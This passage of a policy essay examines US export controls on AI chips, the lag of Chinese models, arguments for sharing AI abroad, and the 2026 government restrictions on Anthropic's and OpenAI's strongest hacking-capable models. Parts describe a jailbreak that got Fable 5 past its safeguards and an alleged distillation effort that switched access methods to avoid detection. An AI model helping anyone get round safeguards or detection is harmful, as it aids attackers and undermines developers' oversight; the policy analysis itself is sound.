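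Researchers can judge fairly confidently whether the controls reduced China's computing power, even without knowing exactly what would have happened otherwise, because a shortage changes how buyers behave. The size of the reduction is harder to estimate because it depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought legally without the controls, and those companies would also have made different plans.

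### The gap between Chinese and American models

Fewer chips should mean weaker models, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much weaker. Egan cites research finding that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If a leader trains a model with R times as much computing power as a follower can afford, and the follower benefits from all the new methods, the follower can match the model after

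lag = 8 × log₂(R) months

With half the leader's computing power, the follower is eight months behind, and with a quarter it is 16 months behind. A control that halves the follower's computing power therefore adds eight months to any existing lag. If methods now improve twice as fast, the control adds only four months. The formula leaves out differences in skill and anything the follower copies.

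Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Raschka found a lag of only three months for the best Chinese open-weight model. By the formula, that would mean its maker had 77% as much computing power as the leader for building the model. That seems unlikely for companies that complain of a chip shortage, so they have probably made up much of the difference in other ways.

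The size of the gap also depends on whether one measures it in months or in index points. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, wherever they came from, had been four months behind closed ones since January, or 8 points on its index. It also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. Closed models had probably been improving faster than that average recently. When the leader speeds up, a follower can match the scores the leader had a few months earlier and still trail by many points.

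Test scores can make the gap look smaller still. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how quickly the score rises. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose those tests, but Kimi K3 also came third on the independent Artificial Analysis index, behind those two models, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

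None of these figures shows the gap widening under the controls, and critics can fairly say that four years of withholding have not produced the long lead supporters hoped for. The controls may still have had an effect. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Without the controls, Chinese laboratories might have caught up or gone ahead. And so many chips got through that the record doesn't show what strict controls would do.

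Distillation makes the effect of withholding chips harder to isolate, because a laboratory that copies another's model needs less computing power to reach the same level. DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance, and Egan notes that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or even conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale for Kimi K3, and of using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Chinese laboratories also have capable researchers of their own, and nobody has published a figure for how much of K3's ability came from Fable.

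The value of distillation is clearer when American companies make it harder. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but did not. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that improved safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new limits on computing power could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says its new design performs as well as models three to four times its size. If that is right, the shortage of computing power is also pushing Chinese companies towards more efficient models.

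Moonshot expects a larger delay. According to the same newspaper's unnamed sources, it usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Raschka's measure of lag adds a day for every day without a new model. If each model starts 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, Moonshot's lag by this measure would peak at about eight months with six months between releases, and at about 14 months with a year between them. The gap for China as a whole would grow less, because other Chinese companies release models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

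These forecasts come from people with an interest in the outcome. A company that wants Washington to relax its rules has reason to exaggerate the harm, though one that wants investors has reason to play it down. The coming year should provide better evidence than the last four, since the rental route is closing quickly and a change in the speed of Chinese releases would be easy to see. But it will be hard to tell how much of any change is due to chips, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time.

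### Chinese chipmaking

The most serious objection to the controls is that they could end China's dependence on American chips. Withholding the chips slows China only as long as it has nothing as good at home. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation were on the American side, even as China hurried to replace American technology.

The best-known evidence for the objection is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in September 2023. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made its 7-nanometre-class processor, which was much more advanced than the 14 to 16 nanometre level at which the controls were meant to stop China. CSIS presents the phone as the most dramatic case of American officials underestimating China's ability to get round technical limits. But a phone processor is much smaller than an AI chip, and one successful product does not show how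 many chips SMIC could make or at what cost.

China has also put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state investment fund, according to Egan. It set up the fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, so some of the progress since 2022 would have happened anyway. The ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which makes Chinese chipmakers richer and more determined. But the ban on chipmaking equipment limits what they can do with the money, and makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to meet the added demand.

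A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that the substitution had worked. Kimi K3 is not that model if Kratsios is right about the Nvidia servers. Moonshot's forecast suggests that domestic chips were not a full replacement in late 2026, because a company that could easily move its training to them would not expect to need twice as long between releases. This evidence shows how far China has got, but not whether the controls sped up its progress. The evidence is less conclusive on this effect than on the other two.

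Selling H200s to China may slow the growth of a Chinese alternative by taking orders away from Huawei, but it also gives Chinese laboratories computing power that they can use at once. The effect on Huawei also depends on Beijing, which can keep buying Chinese chips for the sake of self-sufficiency even when better ones are on sale. Controls on friendly countries carry a different risk. Carnegie warns that if Washington cut off most of the world, other countries would have a strong incentive to help Chinese chipmakers, and Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on the equipment controls that hold those chipmakers back.

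## The argument for sharing

Even a state that could keep its AI to itself might do better by sharing it. Supporters of sharing argue that it is profitable, that it makes everyone's software safer, that it gives other countries less reason to race, and that people elsewhere have a fair claim to some of the benefit. These arguments are independent of one another, and they favour sharing different things. Some supporters also see other countries' eventual dependence on the supplier as a reason to sell, though it is also a reason for those countries to hesitate to buy.

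### Revenue, data and standards

A frontier model costs the same to develop however many people use it. Suppose one costs $1 billion to develop and earns $800 million above its running costs at home and another $500 million abroad. The company has $300 million left to put into the next model, but it would have lost $200 million if it had sold only at home.

In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Jamison (2026) adds that users improve the product by giving the developer data and feedback, and that other firms build software and expertise around the model. He also expects countries that build their economies around American technology to adopt American technical standards, which makes the next American product easier to sell there.

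The argument for sharing assumes that customers stay. They stayed with operating systems because programs written for one would not run on another. But a company that uses a language model through an API can often switch to a competitor by changing a few lines of code and repeating its tests. Many business customers also buy access on condition that the developer does not train on what they send, which weakens the argument that sharing provides training data. Revenue is therefore the strongest reason to share, but a company can earn much of it without offering its newest model to everyone at once, because holding a model back for three months costs far less than leaving a market.

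### Allies who can repair software

Countries run much of the same software. If a German engineer repairs a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, American hospitals get the repair too. A state that lends an ally a model for finding flaws can therefore gain even if it cares only about its own security. Allies also check programs that the lending state's own experts would never look at, such as the one a national health service uses for its records. But the ally needs enough engineers to repair the flaws the model finds, and it has to report them instead of saving them for its own spies.

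The drawback of sharing is that any partner might leak the model. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Anthropic planned to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its scheme for lending the model to defenders. If each partner had a 2% risk of leaking it, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be 26% with 15 partners and about 95% with 150. To keep that chance below 10% with 150 partners, each partner's risk would have to be under 0.07%, or about one in 1,400.

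These figures are less alarming if borrowers have only hosted access. The leader could also keep the model and share only the flaws it finds. That avoids most of the risk but doesn't help find flaws in software that only the ally can examine. The argument for sharing is strongest for lending hosted access to a limited number of foreign organisations that maintain important software of their own.

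### Less reason to race

A country that can rely on someone else's AI has less reason to build its own. The United States tried the same idea with nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, which would help countries develop civilian nuclear power while an international agency monitored the nuclear material. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty extended this into a general agreement in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

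Most of the countries that received civilian nuclear help never built a bomb. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries with civilian nuclear agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Limiting shared technology to peaceful uses is harder with AI, because the same model serves both peaceful and hostile ones.

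Access also discourages a government from racing only if the government expects that access to last. If it expects to lose access, it will pay for an alternative anyway, and the supplier will have shared the technology without getting the restraint it wanted in return.

### A fair claim to the benefits

The moral argument does not require the leading state to gain anything. Companies trained their models on text by people all over the world and paid workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines to label data. People outside the leading states also bear some of the risk. A model that finds flaws in banking software endangers a bank in Nairobi whether or not the bank is allowed to use the model to defend itself.

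Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that countries linked by trade owe one another the same kind of distributive justice that citizens do. Thomas Nagel replied in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) that such duties hold only among people under the same government, and that people owe strangers a more basic duty of humanitarian help. On Nagel's view, a state with a life-saving technology may still have to share it, but it has no duty to make other countries its equals in AI.

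A country can have a claim to the benefits of AI without having a claim to the model itself. A leading state could meet the first claim with new medicines, cheap access to older models, or technical training. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written by Bean for the think tank ORF America, describes substantial demand in poorer countries for teaching in programming and engineering. A country short of electricity and engineers would get little from a model's weights. Fairness is therefore a strong argument for cheap access and training, but a much weaker one for releasing the models that are best at hacking.

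### Weaponised interdependence

Jamison wants American AI to become so essential "that the world cannot live without it". He expects everyone to benefit, but this dependence would also let the supplier threaten to cut off access.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out how such threats work in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Economic networks tend to develop hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. Banks, for example, send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. Farrell and Newman describe two ways in which a state can exploit a hub:

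- It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after a design for a prison in which one guard can see every cell. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money.
- It can cut users off, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, after American pressure.

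A state can watch foreigners through a network hub or cut them off from it only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman found that the United States had used its central place in the internet to watch foreigners, but lacked the institutions to use it to cut them off.

Hosted access to AI fits the theory best, because the supplier can both monitor users and cut them off. For example, a trade ministry that drafts its negotiating positions on a foreign model may be showing them to the other side. Operators of remote compute can also monitor customers and cut them off, though they may learn only who the customers are and how much computing they do.

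Selling chips gives a state less leverage than selling hosted access, because the seller can refuse the next delivery but can't see what the chips compute. No single country controls the whole chip supply, either. Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, notes that the Dutch company ASML dominates the production of chipmaking machines, so Europe has a chokepoint of its own. Once someone has downloaded open weights, the supplier can neither cut off access nor see how they are used. A state that wants leverage should therefore prefer to sell hosted access, while customers worried about dependence should prefer weights they can run themselves.

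The United States has only part of the legal authority that the theory requires. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) calls Washington's control over frontier AI indirect and incomplete, because the laboratories are private firms that need customers abroad. The leading models are also easier to replace than SWIFT. A customer cut off from the best model can switch to the next best, so the threat of a cutoff is only as strong as the gap between the two models plus the trouble of switching. With a Chinese open-weight model about three months behind, that gap may be small for drafting letters but could be large for finding software flaws.

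### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation shows how customers behave when a supplier shares a technology but keeps the power to withdraw it. The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised that civilians could use the system for free. But from 1990 the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal, under a policy it called Selective Availability, so that positions could be wrong by up to about 100 metres.

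The policy soon hurt the United States itself. In the 1991 Gulf War the military had too few of its own receivers and gave troops civilian ones, so it had to switch off the degradation for a time. Later the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that removed most of the error near American coasts, so one part of the government was undoing the work of another. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, and civilian receivers became about ten times more accurate overnight. He said the United States could still deny the signal in a particular region if its security required it.

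Europe still built its own system, Galileo. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europe would otherwise become a vassal of the United States, and European ministers approved the project in 2002. American officials objected, partly because Galileo's planned signal overlapped with a new American military signal, so they could not have jammed one without jamming the other. Europe agreed to change its signal in 2004. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, after Europe had spent billions of euros on it.

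The history of GPS supports the claim that sharing creates dependence, since airlines, shipping companies and phone makers worldwide built their products and services around it. It also suggests that a promise is not enough to keep customers from looking elsewhere. Clinton stopped degrading the civilian signal, but the United States kept the ability to do so. In 2007 it made a firmer commitment by announcing that its next satellites would lack that ability, but by then Europe had already launched a test satellite for its own system, Galileo. Europe had other motives too, including prestige and work for its industry, so fear of losing GPS explains only part of its decision. And the United States did not lose its users, because most new phones receive both systems.

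GPS gave the United States much less control over users than hosted AI gives its supplier. GPS receivers send nothing back to the satellites, so the United States could not monitor users or cut off a single customer. It could only make the signal worse for all civilians in an area. A company hosting a model can monitor each user and refuse service to any of them, so it gains more from a buyer's dependence, and the buyer has more reason to worry about it.

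Replacing an AI supplier also differs from replacing GPS. Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, was still worth having when it arrived 14 years after its approval, because the task of telling people where they are had not changed. A national AI model could be out of date within a year, so its government would have to keep paying for new ones. But a country leaving an American AI supplier can start with an existing open-weight model instead of waiting 14 years.

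A rough calculation shows why a supplier weakens its position by using its power. Suppose losing foreign AI would cost a country $20 billion. If its government thinks this has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is $1 billion, and it should pay no more than that for a complete substitute. If the supplier then cuts off another country and the government raises its estimate to 50%, a substitute is worth up to $10 billion. The supplier may win its dispute with the country it cut off, but every other customer will revise its own estimate of the risk.

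### The American export programme

The United States has made selling AI abroad an official policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), that directs the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI. The full stack includes chips, data centres, cloud services, data, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The order's stated aims include spreading American standards worldwide and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries. It offers chosen exporters federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, but they must still comply with export controls.

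Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that the department invited groups of companies to apply to the programme from April 2026, excluding Chinese companies and technologies. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. The department chose 33 groups on 16 November. Its new rule on data centres abroad took effect three days later, so it was promoting some exports and restricting others in the same week.

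American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the 33 packages, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The Commerce Department now calls the technology SI, for "Super Intelligence". The chosen groups also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. In a separate agreement with Qatar in November, the department agreed to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

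It is too early to tell whether the programme increases sales. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups, according to *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026), and companies of that size already sell worldwide. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, and warns against simply approving deals that industry would make anyway. Counting signed contracts will not show whether the programme works, because it adds a sale only where the buyer would otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier or none.

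### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the State Department launched a companion effort called Pax Silica, a group of countries that agree to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members pledge to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as a reversal of the Diffusion Rule and notes that, as of March, no licensing requirement was attached to the group.

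The European Union joined Pax Silica in June 2026 after member states disagreed about it. Bertuzzi reports that France described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour. The European Commission reassured the doubters that the declaration was not legally binding. Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reports that the Commission also understood an earlier trade statement to guarantee Europe's access to advanced chips, and planned to ask Washington to confirm this. That guarantee did not mention models. When the Commission announced its signature on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), Washington was barring all foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models.

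The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that by then the group had 24 member countries, and that 35 countries had signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI. Bean finds few tangible results so far. One is Pax Pass, a logistics system that will start in Panama with $50 million of American aid, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). It is meant to speed up shipments of AI hardware between members. Bean notes that its tracking data could also help enforce export controls on chips. That would make it a small example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon, because the United States could use a service that members join for convenience to track where the goods go.

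Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has said that its members "say no to weaponised dependency" (Central Chronicle, *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*). Others doubt that this applies to dependence on the United States. Ding Chun, a specialist on Europe at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns in an interview that Europe could be forced to buy more American technology (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). The interview appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in keeping Europe out of Pax Silica, but French officials had raised much the same worry.

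### Whether restriction undermines exports

The cut-off of June 2026 lasted 18 days. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, written for the Brookings Institution, argues that the cut-off badly damaged the export policy because governments will not build on technology they may suddenly lose. He compares it with Edward Snowden's revelation in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary, that American intelligence was collecting data from US internet companies. President Obama alarmed people in other countries by reassuring Americans that the programme did not apply to them. His administration then declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust persisted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

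Kerry notes that 46 countries now put public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Many of these must have begun before June, so the figure shows a wish for independence. The cut-off could strengthen that wish, but the figure doesn't show how much it did. The Snowden comparison is also limited, because American cloud companies kept growing in Europe after 2013. This suggests that customers can distrust a supplier for years and still buy from it if they see nothing better.

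Jamison reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the market. He argues that if Washington blocks ordinary foreign customers, they will buy AI from new suppliers, who will remain after the restrictions end. He also mentions a Chinese model released in June that may match Mythos at hacking and was reportedly trained on Chinese-made chips. If both reports are right, restrictions protect less than their supporters assume. Jamison accepts that the United States should deny advanced capabilities to strategic rivals, and objects only to restrictions on everyone else.

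Supporters of restriction reply that technology the United States sells to friendly countries may not stay there. If, hypothetically, $20 billion bought 400,000 chips for a friendly country and 2% of them ended up in China, those 8,000 chips would be more than ten times the number of H200s at which the November rule requires a licence for a Chinese customer. Nanos and colleagues found actual smuggling through Malaysia and Indonesia. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) describes a November letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of failing to enforce its own controls. Models can leak too, since a rival can distil one through a customer's account.

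The risk of leaks is a weaker argument for restricting hosted access than for restricting chips, and it hardly justifies cutting off all foreigners at once. The State Department maintains that promoting American technology and protecting it are compatible, which is true if buyers know in advance what they can lose and why. Kerry objects as much to sudden changes of policy as to restriction itself.

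Chicago Policy Review suggests selling less advanced systems widely and giving allies revocable access to the strongest ones under written rules. The rules would cover the criteria for each ally's level of access, when Washington may restrict it, and the ally's protections against abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies would report security incidents and limit who else could use the models. This arrangement would reduce the risk of leaks and make the supply more predictable. But Europe built its own navigation system, Galileo, even after the United States had stopped degrading civilian GPS signals, so allies may want more than rules that a later president could change. Firmer commitments would leave Washington with less leverage over countries that depend on its AI.

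## United States restrictions on access to its strongest models

Anthropic itself imposed the first major restriction of 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The US government later issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two newer models worldwide. By July, according to press reports, the government was approving the lists of organisations that could use models like Mythos Preview.

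### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Mythos Preview through a scheme called Project Glasswing, and withheld it from everyone else, including other Americans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The organisations were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products and in open-source programs before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

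The model had already found thousands of software flaws that the software's makers did not know about. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations at home and abroad. It expected many other companies to have equally strong models within six to 12 months. It also said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. The value of a head start therefore depended on how many engineers the partners could assign to these tasks.

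Companies had released models in stages before. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps because it feared people would use it for propaganda. RUSI considers the restrictions on Mythos a continuation of a business model that laboratories had already accepted, though it notes that some observers saw the restrictions as a publicity stunt.

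### Executive Order 14409

On the day Anthropic announced the expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary procedure for reviewing models before their release:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects secret government networks, decides by comparing the model's hacking ability with a classified threshold.
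2. If the model is above the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The order sets no date for public release. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

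The government aimed to protect American computer systems before attackers had models like Mythos. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own defences, and told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to discover what a model can do, and that the details companies hand over could make federal systems a more attractive target for spies.

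A full thirty-day review would use up about a third of the American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model before any company could use the new American model. But rivals couldn't use the model during the review either, so they couldn't distil it.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company prepared partly by doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. But a week earlier Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone.

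Fable 5 was available for three days. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

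Late that afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. The ban covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the ban mostly cut off foreigners whom Washington did not regard as enemies.

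The order barred only foreigners from using the two models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

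### The disputed flaw

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked, but people disagree about how dangerous this was.

Rozenshtein recounts the government's case as David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, described it. According to Sacks, a trusted partner demonstrated the jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and presented the export order as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access.

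Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. When the company repeated Amazon's work with weaker models, several of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warns that if governments recalled every model with a weakness of this size, companies would have to stop releasing new ones.

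If that comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from a Chinese model beyond the reach of American law. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it, but Anthropic had shown her the report. The government gave Anthropic no details in writing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

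Officials could reasonably have feared that a small hole in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But the same risk applies to every strong model on the market, and Reddie also argues that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse. The government therefore needed a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, and it did not have one.

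Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would make decisions more predictable, but the companies writing it have an interest in setting a high threshold for recalls.

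### Partial release and reversal

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still discussing access for Glasswing's foreign members with officials.

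The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the method Amazon had reported, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to ban the model.

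Under Lutnick's conditions, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered officials earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their tests. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report from his letter. He publicly described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a much broader test than whether a company has repaired a particular flaw.

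### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

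OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies while withholding it from everyone else, in the United States and abroad. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to the arrangement as a long-term default because it kept the best tools from the public, people defending computer systems and partners abroad.

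OpenAI's tests partly support the government's comparison with Mythos. On one hacking benchmark, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview with only a third as much text output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The administration cleared the model for broad release on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. Officials had already been looking at it for about a month before that.

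The government's role soon extended to the companies' existing programmes. On 18 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, citing CNBC, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar scheme. The approvals went through Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

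A place on these lists is valuable because a bank or software company with early access can fix its systems before its competitors do. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand for places and widespread confusion about the programme.

### The unpublished framework

Trump's order gave agencies until the start of August to design the voluntary framework. Officials previewed it on 4 August to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. They did not publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, so other developers and allied governments had to guess what it contained.

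People at the meetings told reporters that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open models, wherever they come from, although Mitchell reports that officials were considering whether to include them.

The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because open-weight releases cannot be recalled, yet they get no review. But there are practical reasons for it. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their makers are unlikely to volunteer for tests by the NSA. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The best American open-weight model is far enough behind the closed ones that it may well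 fall below the framework's threshold anyway. That could change quickly if an American company published the weights of its newest model.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework's publication. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and argues that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and it remained so in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published that month, lists among the open questions which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's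 launch.

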